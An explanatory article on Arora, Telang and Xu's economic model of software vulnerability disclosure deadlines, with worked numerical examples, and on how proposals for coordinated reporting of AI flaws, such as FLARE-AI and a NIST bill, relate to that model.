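# Arora and Telang's models of vulnerability disclosure and their use for flaws in AI systems

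## What problem were Arora and Telang trying to solve?

A software vulnerability is a defect in a program that an attacker can exploit, for example to take over the machine the program runs on. Vulnerability disclosure means telling the vendor that makes the program, its users, or everyone about the defect. The vendor needs to know about it to write a patch, which is a change to the program that removes the defect. Before a patch exists, users can sometimes protect themselves with a workaround, such as switching off the affected feature. But attackers can use the same information to break in. So whoever finds a vulnerability has to decide whom to tell, and somebody has to decide how long to wait before telling the public.

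Ashish Arora and Rahul Telang, both then at Carnegie Mellon University, built an economic model of how long a coordinator (the body that receives a report, tells the vendor and decides when to publish) should keep a vulnerability secret. Hao Xu coauthored the formal version. Arora and Telang had the ordinary software of the early 2000s in mind, but proposals for reporting flaws in AI systems now cite their work.

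### The dispute over deadlines

The mailing list Bugtraq began in 1993, partly out of frustration with the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a coordinator at Carnegie Mellon. Bugtraq published vulnerabilities whether or not the vendor had responded, a practice called full disclosure, and by early 2000 it had more than 40,000 subscribers. In October 2000, Shawn Hernan (2000) announced on Bugtraq, in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, that CERT/CC would publish reported vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, even if there was no patch. It could publish sooner if attackers were already active, or later if the fix required changing an established standard. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day deadline.

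The Organization for Internet Safety, a consortium of software vendors and security firms, proposed a shorter wait in 2003. According to a summary on the news site OODA Loop, its voluntary guidelines typically gave the vendor 30 days before any public announcement, then held back technical details for another 30 days while users fixed their systems. An attacker would therefore have waited about 60 days for those details.

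Elias Levy, Bugtraq's moderator, argued for publishing the full details of vulnerabilities in August 2001, weeks after the Code Red worm had spread through web servers running Microsoft software. Critics blamed the security firm eEye, whose advisory had described the vulnerability in detail. Levy (2001), in *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil*, replied that Code Red descended from an older worm, which had exploited a defect whose details nobody had published. He also said that Code Red used a more sophisticated method than the one eEye described. He expected that a closed circle of vendors and security firms would leak details, as smaller circles already had. He also argued that disclosure put pressure on vendors, who by his account were not making patches at all in Bugtraq's early days.

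Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, took the other side two months later. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) listed five recent worms and pointed out that each had exploited a vulnerability after someone published step-by-step instructions for doing so. Some of the worms reused the published code and file names. He argued that administrators gain nothing from such instructions because they can install a patch without knowing how the attack works. He also warned that if openness kept leading to attacks, vendors would stop being open.

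Culp says the worms used the published techniques, but Levy says Code Red did not, so they cannot both be right about that worm. Culp's evidence also shows that patches for these vulnerabilities had been out before the worms struck, in some cases for as much as a year, and that few people had installed them. Neither man dwelt on this problem, which a deadline for the vendor would not solve because the patches already existed.

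The two camps' policies were closer than their rhetoric suggests. Culp wanted finders to tell the vendor, wait for the patch and then publish everything except instructions for exploiting the flaw. CERT/CC would not distribute exploits (working attack code) either. Culp's scheme had no remedy for a vendor that never finished the patch. CERT/CC (2000) addressed this problem in questions and answers that accompanied its new policy, arguing that if no responsible body publishes, the people who find vulnerabilities often feel they must go public themselves to make the vendor act. But its only reason for choosing 45 days rather than 15 or 30 was that 45 was already "a pretty tough deadline for a large organization to meet." This was a practitioner's judgement, perhaps a good one, and nobody had a method for deriving a deadline from the interests at stake.

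### Rescorla's objection

Eric Rescorla had a more basic doubt about whether finding and publishing vulnerabilities does much good. Rescorla (2005) tried to measure the benefit in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* and could not find a clear one.

His argument starts with a researcher who is the first person anywhere to discover a vulnerability. If she discloses it, a patch comes out, attackers learn of the defect at the same moment, and users who are slow to patch suffer losses C_pub. If she keeps quiet, there may be no loss at all. The danger is rediscovery: attackers may find the vulnerability on their own, exploit it in private for a while at a cost C_priv, and then cause the public losses as well once the news gets out. With p as the probability of rediscovery, Rescorla finds that disclosure reduces expected losses only if

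p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

Suppose private exploitation costs a tenth as much as public exploitation. Then rediscovery has to be about 91% likely before disclosure pays.

To estimate p, Rescorla used ICAT, a public database of vulnerabilities. If a program has a limited number of vulnerabilities and people keep finding them, the rate of new finds should fall as the program ages, and any one vulnerability has a fair chance of being found again. If the rate stays flat, the supply is effectively unlimited and p is close to zero. Rescorla could not rule out a flat rate. When he read the data as favourably to disclosure as he could, he estimated that the supply had a half-life of about two and a half years in one passage and three and a half in another.

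Even if every vulnerability is eventually found, he saw a reason not to disclose, because people prefer a loss later to the same loss now. At a discount rate of 3% a year, discovery by attackers would have to be 12% more costly than discovery by a well-meaning researcher before disclosure became the better choice. At a rate of 12%, it would have to be 52% more costly. He thought even a 10% difference was unlikely, citing a claim that secret exploits leak within about a month.

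Rescorla called his data "quite bad" and limited his conclusion to routine new instances of known kinds of defect. Later work weakened that conclusion. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Andy Ozment studied the operating system OpenBSD and found that its stock of vulnerabilities was shrinking, though an update with Stuart Schechter, using more data, found that the decline began later and was slower. Ozment also found strong anecdotal evidence that people working independently do find the same vulnerability.

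For a deadline policy, Rescorla's more important omission is the pressure that disclosure puts on vendors, which interested Arora and Telang. He assumed that patch and publication arrive together, so the vendor in his calculation never has to be hurried. He also set aside the idea that embarrassment improves vendors' behaviour, saying there was no good data for it and some anecdotes against it.

### From a magazine article to a formal model

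Both lines of work came out of a workshop on the economics of information security at the University of Minnesota in May 2004. The magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* printed the two articles back to back in January 2005. The issue's introduction, *Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Schneier, 2005), presented them as opposing views but added that they did not necessarily contradict each other, since Rescorla worked from vulnerability statistics and Arora and Telang followed a single representative vulnerability through an idealised life cycle.

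In *Economics of Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora and Telang (2005) offered a framework for choosing a disclosure policy. They argued that the outcome of any policy depends on software vendors, users, and both well-meaning and malicious hackers, so choosing sensibly requires evidence on how these groups react. They presented two initial sets of data, one on how vendors respond to disclosure and the other on attacks against honeypots, which are decoy machines with no legitimate users, so nearly every connection to them is suspect. They leaned towards more aggressive disclosure in some cases, to push vendors to spend more on patches.

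Arora, Telang and Xu presented their formal model at the Minnesota workshop in a paper that the reference list of *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* records as "An economic model of software vulnerability disclosure." The model was not yet widely known among practitioners. In January 2005, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, *Towards an Economic Analysis of Disclosure*, suggested that nobody had modelled the economics of disclosure and sketched a list of costs from scratch. A reader then supplied a link to the workshop paper. Another commenter noticed that the list omitted the cost to users of having attackers exploit the vulnerability on their machines, which is central to the formal model. The finished version appeared in *Management Science* in April 2008 as *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008).

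### The parts of the 2008 model

The model has four participants: a coordinator, a vendor, the users of the vendor's product, and attackers. Only the coordinator and the vendor make choices. Arora and colleagues call the coordinator a "social planner," meaning that it cares about total cost to everyone and has no interest of its own. The model represents users and attackers as curves that describe how much harm happens and how soon. The person who found the vulnerability has no further role after reporting it.

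Time starts at zero, when the coordinator passes the report to the vendor. The coordinator announces a protected period T, the time the vendor gets before publication. Knowing T, the vendor chooses the patch release time τ (tau), which may be before or after publication. Bugtraq's practice of instant disclosure corresponds to T = 0, and CERT/CC's rule is T = 45 days. The opposite extreme from instant disclosure is a secrecy policy, under which the coordinator publishes nothing before the product's life ends.

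The outcome depends on the order of moves and on whether the vendor believes the coordinator will keep to its deadline. A vendor that expects an extension on day 44 will plan around it. The model therefore assumes that the coordinator is credibly committed to publishing at T, whatever the vendor has done by then. In its policy, CERT/CC commits to publishing regardless of patches, but it also promises to negotiate other schedules with vendors "when required," so its commitment is weaker than the one in the model.

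Taking longer to patch a vulnerability saves the vendor money but exposes users to more harm. The patch cost C(τ) is what the vendor spends to have a patch ready at time τ. It falls as τ grows, because a rushed patch means taking engineers off other work. The user loss l(y) is the total harm to users when attackers have known of the vulnerability for a time y with no patch available. Arora and colleagues assume it grows ever faster with y, so the second week of exposure does more damage than the first.

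Earlier research by Browne and colleagues, which Rescorla describes, gives some support for that shape. It found that break-ins stay fairly rare while only a description of the flaw is circulating, then increase dramatically once tools for exploiting it appear. But it also found that total break-ins grow roughly with the square root of time since disclosure, a curve that flattens. Those counts presumably include a period when users were already patching, so they don't settle how losses grow while no patch exists, but they do make the assumption less certain.

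The last part of the model is rediscovery, represented by F(x), the probability that attackers have found the vulnerability on their own by time x. F plays the role of Rescorla's p, but is a curve over time instead of a single number. Together, F and l give the expected loss to users, L(τ, T), which depends on whether the patch is ready before the deadline.

If the vendor releases the patch before or at publication (τ ≤ T), then

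L(τ, T) = ∫₀^τ l(τ − x) dF(x).

Users suffer a loss only if attackers rediscover the vulnerability at some time x before the patch arrives at time τ. Users are then exposed for τ − x days and lose l(τ − x). The integral adds up these losses over every possible x, each weighted by its probability. If publication is set for day 45 (T = 45) and the patch arrives on day 30 (τ = 30), rediscovery on day 20 exposes users for ten days. If attackers have not rediscovered the vulnerability by day 30, users lose nothing, and publication on day 45 does no harm.

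If the patch comes after publication (τ > T), then

L(τ, T) = ∫₀^T l(τ − x) dF(x) + [1 − F(T)] × l(τ − T).

The integral again covers rediscovery, but now only up to the deadline. The product after the plus sign covers the case in which attackers have not found the vulnerability by T, which has probability 1 − F(T). They then learn of it from the publication, and users are exposed from T until the patch. If the patch in the example arrives on day 60 instead, rediscovery on day 20 leads to 40 days of exposure. If attackers have found nothing by day 45, the coordinator's publication on that day exposes users for 15 days.

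Both formulas assume that users install the patch as soon as it exists, so the harm stops at τ. The worms Culp cited are evidence that users don't install patches that quickly. Arora and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension where the share of users who install a patch depends on its quality.

### Why the vendor waits too long

A vendor does not bear all of L. Some of the loss comes back to it through angry customers and damage to its reputation, but most of a break-in falls on the people whose machines the attackers enter. Anderson and Schneier give the same reason for the success of insecure operating systems, whose makers leave much of the cost with their customers. The model captures this with an internalization factor λ (lambda), a number between 0 and 1 for the share of users' losses that the vendor counts as its own cost. The vendor chooses τ to minimise

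C(τ) + λL(τ, T),

while society as a whole would want the smallest possible value of

C(τ) + L(τ, T).

If one more day of delay saves the vendor $1,000 in patch costs and adds $3,000 to users' expected losses, a vendor with a λ of 0.25 counts only $750 of those losses. It takes the extra day and gains $250, while vendor and users together are $2,000 worse off. The vendor keeps waiting until a day's saving has shrunk to λ times the day's added loss. The best date for society is earlier, when the saving equals the full added loss. The two dates coincide if λ is 1. For any smaller λ, a vendor left to itself patches too late, and the gap widens as λ falls. The coordinator sets T, not τ, so it can only change how much the vendor stands to lose by waiting.

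## How does a disclosure deadline change when a vendor fixes a flaw?

The vendor picks its patch date after hearing the deadline, so Arora and colleagues solve the model backwards. They work out which date the vendor would choose for each possible deadline T, then look for the T with the lowest total cost.

### The vendor's response

Each extra day a vendor takes to fix a vulnerability is certain to hurt users once the vulnerability is public, but before then it hurts them only if attackers have already found it on their own.

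Theorem 1 of *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* describes what the vendor does:

- If T is short, it patches after publication.
- If T is middling, it patches exactly on the deadline.
- If T is long, it patches on the date it would have chosen under secrecy, and the deadline changes nothing.

A disclosure deadline makes the vendor patch sooner even when the vendor misses it. Cutting a day from the deadline, T, means users have been exposed for longer by any given date, and because losses accelerate, each further day of delay adds a larger loss. But the vendor brings the patch forward by less than a day, so users wait longer for it after the flaw is published.

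The middle range exists only if even a brief exposure after publication costs users something. Write l′(y) for the speed at which losses mount after y days of exposure. Just before the deadline, delay adds to expected losses at the rate

A(T) = ∫₀^T l′(T − x) dF(x).

Just after the deadline, the rate is

A(T) + [1 − F(T)] × l′(0).

The added term is the probability that attackers knew nothing of the flaw until the coordinator published it, multiplied by l′(0), the speed at which losses begin. If l′(0) is above 0, the daily cost of delay jumps on day T. A vendor will then patch on day T if its daily saving from delay is between λ times the rate before the jump and λ times the rate after it. If l′(0) is 0, there is no jump, and the vendor patches slightly late because being an hour late costs almost nothing.

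The slope l′(0) is above 0 if attackers can use a published vulnerability within hours, because losses then start at once. If they need a week to build a working attack, the loss curve starts flat and l′(0) is 0.

### The coordinator's choice

Theorems 2 and 3 deal with the coordinator. Call the socially best patch date τ*. On that date, the vendor's daily saving equals A(τ*). The coordinator can get this date by setting T = τ*, provided that the vendor will keep to the deadline. It will do so if

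λ × {A(τ*) + [1 − F(τ*)] × l′(0)} ≥ A(τ*).

The condition is easier to meet when the vendor bears a large share of users' losses, when attackers are unlikely to have found the vulnerability already, and when publication does harm quickly. When it is met, the patch and the announcement come out on the same day, so publication exposes nobody.

If the condition fails, a deadline at τ* only leads to a late patch and a period when users are certain to be exposed. The best deadline T is then later than τ*, but still earlier than the date the vendor would pick under secrecy, because some pressure on the vendor is useful. The coordinator stops shortening the deadline when the benefit of an earlier patch no longer outweighs the harm from longer exposure after publication.

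A vendor that bears more of its users' losses (a higher λ) should get a shorter deadline. It patches soon after publication, so an early deadline exposes users only briefly. A vendor with a low λ needs more pushing but reacts weakly to it, so the same deadline mostly helps attackers. A uniform rule such as CERT/CC's 45 days therefore can't be best for every vendor, even if all their vulnerabilities are equally dangerous.

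### A worked example

Arora and colleagues illustrate the model with a patch cost of C = 50000/τ^0.75 and a user loss of l = 25y², with time in days. Attackers are equally likely to rediscover the vulnerability on any of the first 300 days, and λ is 0.1. A patch on day 10 costs the vendor about 8,900, and a patch on day 60 costs about 2,300. Ten days of exposure cost users 2,500, and twenty days cost them 10,000.

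With these curves, the expected loss under secrecy is τ³/36. The vendor minimises 50000/τ^0.75 + τ³/360, so it patches on day 59. The socially optimal patch date, which minimises 50000/τ^0.75 + τ³/36, is day 32. Under instant disclosure, the loss is 25τ² and the vendor patches on day 26. The best deadline has no similarly simple formula and must be found numerically. The results below were calculated from the model's formulas and do not appear in the paper.

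| Policy | Deadline | Patch arrives | Total social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant disclosure | day 0 | day 26 | about 20,800 |
| Secrecy | none | day 59 | about 8,200 |
| Best deadline | day 41 | day 47 | about 6,500 |
| Social ideal | not attainable | day 32 | about 4,600 |

Instant disclosure produces the fastest patch of any policy, even faster than the ideal, but the worst result. Users are exposed for all 26 days before the patch, and their losses make up nearly four fifths of the total. Under secrecy, they wait more than twice as long, but there is an 80% chance that attackers don't find the flaw before the patch arrives. The best deadline, which the vendor misses by six days, closes about half of the gap between secrecy and the ideal.

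Arora and colleagues report a gain of 25–30% over secrecy and say that instant disclosure is 300–400% worse. In the recalculation, secrecy costs 26% more than the best deadline, which agrees with the first figure only if the best deadline is the base. Measured from secrecy, the saving is 21%. Instant disclosure costs 3.2 times as much as the best deadline, or 220% more, which fits the published range only if "300–400%" means three to four times the cost. The ranking of the policies is the same either way.

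A best deadline of 41 days is only weak support for CERT/CC's 45. Arora and colleagues chose the parameters so that the model would produce patch times like those observed in practice, so the match with real patch times is not an independent test of the model. Because the 41-day deadline is calculated from the same parameters, it isn't independent evidence either.

In the same calculation, the best deadline for a vendor with a λ of 0.3 is 34 days instead of 41, and the patch arrives on day 37. If the coordinator also gave the original vendor 34 days, that vendor's users would be exposed for nearly nine days after publication, compared with fewer than three for users of the vendor with the higher λ.

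In the example, the vendor never patches exactly on a deadline that binds it, because l = 25y² has zero slope at y = 0. Suppose users also lose 2,000 a day from the start of exposure, so that l = 25y² + 2000y. With λ back at 0.1, the vendor would wait until day 45 under secrecy, but it would keep to any deadline from about day 20 to day 45. The socially best date is now day 21, so the coordinator can set that as the deadline. This change in how losses begin would be hard to measure in practice, but it lets a deadline recover all of the possible gain instead of half.

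### When attackers find the flaw sooner

Under the 300-day assumption, the probability that attackers have rediscovered the vulnerability by the time the patch arrives on day 47 is only 16%. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) lists patching faster than independent rediscovery as one of the conditions for the model's result. It argues that AI agents are reducing the vendor's head start, because different people can now easily find the same vulnerability.

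Organisations that report vulnerabilities are already shortening their disclosure deadlines. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced in November that Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, would publish after 60 days instead of 90 from February 2027, and after 30 days from January 2028. She wrote that the benefits of delay are declining because attackers are more likely to find the vulnerability in the meantime. Three days later, Anthropic announced in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it would cut its window from 90 days to 30 for serious vulnerabilities and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. It also reported seeing more rediscovery as AI models improve.

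Shortening the 300 days in the original example to 30, with everything else unchanged, shows the effect of faster rediscovery in the model. This calculation is also new, not from the paper. The vendor now patches on day 32 even under secrecy, because the growing risk to users gives it a reason to hurry. The total cost is about 12,980. The best deadline is day 24, which brings the patch forward by a few hours and lowers the cost to about 12,920. The ideal would be a patch on day 17, at a cost of about 7,300.

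In this version the best deadline gets shorter, in line with the new policies, but it has almost no effect. By day 24 there is an 80% chance that attackers already know about the flaw, so publication adds little to the harm the vendor weighs. A much earlier deadline would put more pressure on the vendor, but it would also expose users who might still have been safe. A 30-day deadline has no effect, because attackers are certain to have found the flaw by then.

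Silvanovich says that language models have also let attackers exploit vulnerabilities faster, which would raise l′(0) and give the vendor more reason to meet the deadline. The jump at the deadline is [1 − F(T)] × l′(0), so faster exploitation enlarges it, while faster rediscovery shrinks it. In the variant where exposure costs 2,000 a day from the start, the vendor meets binding deadlines between days 20 and 45 with 300-day rediscovery, but only those between days 18 and 21 with 30-day rediscovery. Faster rediscovery has the larger effect in this case, but it might not with other numbers.

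Other changes help much more than a deadline when rediscovery is this fast. In the original example with 30-day rediscovery, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 under secrecy brings the patch forward to day 24 and cuts the total cost to about 8,450. Halving the cost of patching, with λ left at 0.1, brings the patch forward to day 27 and cuts the total to about 7,440. Anthropic says it will include a patch or mitigation with its reports where possible. In the model, this lowers the cost of patching, C, and it may do more good than the shorter window announced alongside it.

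Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether severity should affect the deadline. Silvanovich argues that severity is a poor basis for disclosure decisions because it has no effect on how likely attackers are to find a vulnerability. Anthropic gives vendors less time to fix more serious vulnerabilities, and the model supports this. In the original 300-day example, doubling users' losses while leaving the chance of rediscovery unchanged shortens the best deadline from 41 days to 34, because the coordinator is trying to reduce harm, not just the odds of discovery. Project Zero also has a practical reason for its rule, which is that it wants a policy it can automate without negotiating over each report.

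### A rival model and the limits of this one

Hasan Cavusoglu, Huseyin Cavusoglu and Srinivasan Raghunathan built a rival model that defines social cost differently, and found that vendors may patch too early. That can't happen under secrecy in Arora and colleagues' model, because λ is never above 1. It could happen if, for example, a vendor lost more from bad publicity than its customers lost from break-ins, and the coordinator left the vendor's lost reputation out of social cost. Because the two models count different losses in social cost, we can't tell from patch dates alone which is right.

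According to Silvanovich, the vendors that Project Zero consulted warned of another problem with short deadlines, which is that a vendor unable to meet one might give up. Cavusoglu and colleagues allow for a vendor that releases no patch, but in Arora and colleagues' example the vendor always patches eventually, and a shorter deadline never makes it slower. Project Zero responded by phasing in its deadlines to give vendors time to improve how they work.

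The consulted vendors also worried that a strict deadline would make them fix less severe vulnerabilities before worse ones they had learned about in other ways. A model of a single vulnerability can't capture this. C includes the cost of taking engineers off other work, but L doesn't include the harm to users from the vulnerabilities those engineers would have fixed.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They assume that the costs are known, but a real coordinator would have to estimate the vendor's patch cost, users' losses and λ, and the vendor has an incentive to exaggerate how long a patch takes. They also model only one vendor. If several companies ship the same defective code, one deadline has to serve all of them, and the first patch can reveal the vulnerability to attackers while the others are still working on theirs.

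The vendor in the model also cannot speed up after publication, because it chooses its patch date at the start and keeps to it. Real vendors can move engineers onto a problem once it is public, which would shorten users' exposure and make early publication less harmful than in the example. But a vendor that knows it can rush later may also put off starting, so the effect on the best deadline is unclear.

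## How do proposals for reporting AI flaws use this work?

The AI proposals draw more on the field evidence that Arora, Telang and their colleagues gathered about vendors than on the model. That evidence shows whether vendors patch sooner once a vulnerability is public, which is a simpler question than which deadline is best.

### Do vendors patch faster after disclosure?

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang (2010) compared how quickly vendors released patches before and after a vulnerability became public. They combined records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq. The two had different rules on when to disclose vulnerabilities, so vendors faced different amounts of pressure to release patches.

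The main estimate is that publication multiplied the hazard rate by nearly two and a half. The hazard rate is the chance that a vendor releases its patch on a given day if it has not already done so. Open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source ones, and severe vulnerabilities got patches sooner than mild ones. Vendors were slower to patch vulnerabilities that CERT/CC had not published, perhaps because CERT/CC took on the more important cases or had better contacts. A second public data set gave consistent results.

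A rough calculation shows how a factor of 2.5 could change patch dates. Suppose a vendor under no pressure takes 61 days on average and has the same chance of finishing on each day it is still working. Suppose it also ignores the deadline until the day of publication, when its daily chance of finishing is multiplied by 2.5. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from the study.

| Deadline | Average patch date | Average days public without a patch |
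|---|---|---|
| none | day 61 | 0 |
| day 90 | day 53 | 6 |
| day 45 | day 44 | 12 |
| day 30 | day 39 | 15 |
| day 0 | day 24 | 24 |

With each shorter deadline, the patch comes sooner but users are exposed for longer after publication. The estimate can't show which deadline is best because it leaves out rediscovery and users' losses, both of which the model includes.

The 61 days come from field data in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, where patches took about 61 days on average under secrecy and about 31 under instant disclosure. The table's 24 days for instant disclosure is therefore too low, probably because a patch takes some minimum time to write and test however hard the vendor tries. The worked example's patch dates, days 26 and 59, were chosen to be close to these averages.

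Almost 15% of patches in the field data came out on the day of disclosure. This fits the model's prediction that some vendors patch exactly on the deadline. But the same pattern would appear if coordinators waited for the patch and disclosed the flaw at the same time, in which case the vendor set the date. The 2008 paper also reports that attacks increase after disclosure, as the model assumes.

The timing of disclosure wasn't random. If finders went public sooner with vulnerabilities that attackers were already using, vendors would have hurried to patch them anyway, and the estimate overstates the effect of disclosure. Selection alone probably doesn't explain an effect this large, but the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size.

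### A coordinator for AI flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre, Ruth Appel and 32 coauthors, calls for a coordinator for general-purpose AI systems (those usable for many tasks, such as chatbots built on large language models). The paper is about AI flaws, meaning any conditions or behaviours of an AI system that allow a breach of a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. The term is wider than "vulnerability" and includes, for example, a chatbot's bad advice on mental health.

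*A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), an account of the proposal from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes two ways people now report these flaws. They email the developer and never hear what came of it, or they post the flaw on social media. In Arora and Telang's model, the email amounts to a secrecy policy and the post to instant disclosure, and nobody is in a position to choose a disclosure date in between.

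Much of the proposal deals with what happens before a finder submits a report, and so before the period the model covers. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel explain why many AI researchers never submit one. They don't know what to report or to whom, and a developer's terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, which a lawyer could read as covering their tests. Some report a flaw to only one developer, even though other developers' systems share it.

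A proposed standard AI Flaw Report is meant to clear up the confusion. It would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy the flaw breaches. An AI system may produce a bad output only some of the time, so the reporter would add statistics on how often it appears. To reduce the legal risk, developers would offer a safe harbor, a promise not to sue researchers unless there was evidence that the researchers had broken the rules for testing. Developers would also pay flaw bounties, extending the rewards that software companies offer for security bugs to safety and trustworthiness problems.

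In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found these gaps in a study of the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. No reporting channel existed at 36% of the vendors, and only 48 vendors had policies that mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Two thirds of those 48 policies included a safe harbor, compared with 18% of the other 120 policies. Overall, about one in five of the 264 vendors offered a safe harbor.

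Even a vendor with a good policy may refuse the report. The policies mentioned jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) 11 times, but only three vendors accepted them. Hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) were mentioned seven times and were in scope once. Some companies send such reports to a separate channel, so someone may still read a report that the bounty rules exclude. But a deadline can't speed up a patch if the vendor never takes up the report.

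The Disclosure Coordination Center is the part of the proposal closest to Arora and Telang's work. It would receive flaw reports and pass them to those who could act on them, including model developers, companies that host models, makers of apps and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the Center would set that delay and handle requests to extend it.

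The Center would act as the model's coordinator, and the delay before publication corresponds to the protected period T. Limiting the delay to sensitive flaws also makes sense in the model, where secrecy is useful only if attackers would learn something from publication. However, the model has one vendor, and the Center would often deal with many.

The Center would be less firmly committed to its deadlines than the coordinator in the model, because it could grant extensions. Extensions are still useful, since the Center can't know in advance how hard a flaw is to fix and may learn something about this from a developer's request. Longpre and Appel tie extensions to carrying out mitigations, so the Center could ask for evidence of progress before granting one.

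Stanford HAI says the Center would also be a public clearinghouse of known flaws and of developers' efforts to address them, which might matter more than the deadline. If customers used it to avoid developers that leave flaws unfixed, those developers would bear more of the losses from delay. In the model this is a higher λ, which helped much more than any deadline in the example with fast rediscovery. It is unclear whether customers would consult the clearinghouse.

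Longpre and Appel call for "appropriate" disclosure periods but don't say how long they should be or how to calculate them. The announcement leaves that decision to the Center. Arora and Telang's model was built to inform the same decision, but the announcement doesn't include its method.

### FLARE-AI leaves the date to the reporter

A working demo of the reporting system now exists. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first surveyed 12 existing systems run by AI developers, security organisations and databases of AI incidents. Nine have some way for a report to become public, eight coordinate with other organisations, and three accept anonymous reports.

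Nine of the 12 in the survey have a route to publication, but the survey did not cover whether anything is published or when. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers make reports public or share them with competitors. Organisations that receive reports said they need to know whether the reporter has gone public or is about to, because it affects which cases they handle first. Only the forms of CERT/CC and Google's bounty programme include a question about this.

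FLARE-AI is meant to spare reporters from filling in a separate form for every organisation. These forms have 7 to 53 fields, and a researcher reporting a transferable flaw (one found in one AI system that is also present in others) may need several of them. The FLARE-AI form has six required fields and more optional ones. It turns the answers into a standard machine-readable report, which the reporter can choose to send to developers, government agencies, databases and coordinators. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations on the design. For now, reports go only to a few organisations that have agreed to receive them, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026).

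FLARE-AI sets no disclosure period. The reporter can state whether she plans to publish, roughly when, and where. In a sample report about extracting part of an OpenAI model's weights through its programming interface, the timeline is "Short-term (1-30 days)." Recipients then know what to expect, but FLARE-AI doesn't enforce the timeline. By default it doesn't store the report, so it couldn't publish it on day 30 even if the developer had done nothing.

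The finder, not a coordinator, therefore decides when to disclose. A finder may have her own reasons to disclose early or late, such as a conference date or a bounty. The experts' feedback showed that anonymity makes disclosure timelines harder to coordinate, presumably because a developer can't ask an unknown person for more time. FLARE-AI makes contact details optional but encourages reporters to give them.

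*FLARE-AI* cites Arora, Krishnan and colleagues for the claim that disclosure by third parties has "greatly accelerated corporate patch releases," but does not cite the 2008 model. The claim is a fair summary of software security, but "disclosure" can mean telling the vendor or telling the public, and the 2010 estimate is for telling the public. A private report gives a developer information without putting it under the same pressure. A system that delivers private reports well but leaves publication optional therefore can't count on an effect as large as the 2010 estimate, which was a factor of two and a half.

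FLARE-AI may still speed up fixes simply because developers can't fix flaws they don't know about. That benefit doesn't depend on the 2010 study. If a submission reaches five developers instead of one, four more can start work, with or without a deadline.

Longpre and colleagues raise the question of timing but leave it to policymakers, who "should consider how disclosure timelines balance security research incentives against harm prevention." The balance in the 2008 model is slightly different. If long delays discourage researchers from looking for flaws or reporting them, that is a further drawback of secrecy, and the model has no term for it.

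### Where a deadline might come from

A disclosure deadline for AI flaws could come from CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that a FLARE-AI user can send a report to the university's Software Engineering Institute, where CERT/CC is based. The institute can then coordinate disclosure among the affected vendors. If CERT/CC handled such a case under its ordinary policy, the default deadline would be 45 days, which is older than both Arora and Telang's model and the field evidence.

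AI vendors' own policies offer little guidance on when a flaw may be published. Piao and colleagues found commitments on timing in 65% of the policies that mention AI and 31% of the rest, which together represent roughly a quarter of all vendors in the sample. These range from "within 90 days" to "as soon as possible," and they typically cover when the vendor will respond or resolve the problem, not when anyone may publish. CERT/CC publishes 45 days after a report by default, so a vendor that took 90 days to respond could still be silent 45 days after the flaw became public.

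In the United States, Congress could give the question to a federal agency. Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), H.R. 9333, on 18 June 2026. The official record shows that the bill was referred to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. CyberScoop reported in *House panel moves bill that adds AI systems to National Vulnerability Database* (2024) that an earlier bill from Ross and two colleagues passed a House committee in September 2024. That bill did not become law, and H.R. 9333 will lapse too unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

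Ross also offered a replacement text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026). It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, run a voluntary programme for reporting and tracking AI flaws. NIST would bring together companies, academics, nonprofits and other agencies to agree on definitions, ways of ranking flaws by severity, and reporting procedures. It would also set up a national database of AI flaws or adapt an existing one. The amendment defines a flaw in nearly the same words as *FLARE-AI*, but adds that a flaw need not involve malicious intent or actual harm.

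The sponsors describe a narrower purpose. In *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, Ross's office presents the programme as a way for AI developers to disclose vulnerabilities in their own models before anyone can exploit them. A developer reporting its own flaw already knows about it, but might still need a deadline to fix it. The substitute text does not limit reporting to developers, so it could also cover the outside researchers that Longpre and Appel have in mind.

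The bill contains no protected period. Under it, the participants would develop norms for disclosure, "including when it is appropriate to publicly disclose such flaws," and NIST would have to consider existing norms on publication when it builds the database. The bill doesn't give NIST the power to publish a flaw on a fixed date over a developer's objection, which is the only power the coordinator has in Arora and Telang's model. NIST would report to Congress within three years of the bill becoming law. The group that writes the norms could use the model to compare deadlines, but the bill doesn't require it to estimate the costs on either side before it picks one.

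## Which of the model's assumptions hold for AI flaws?

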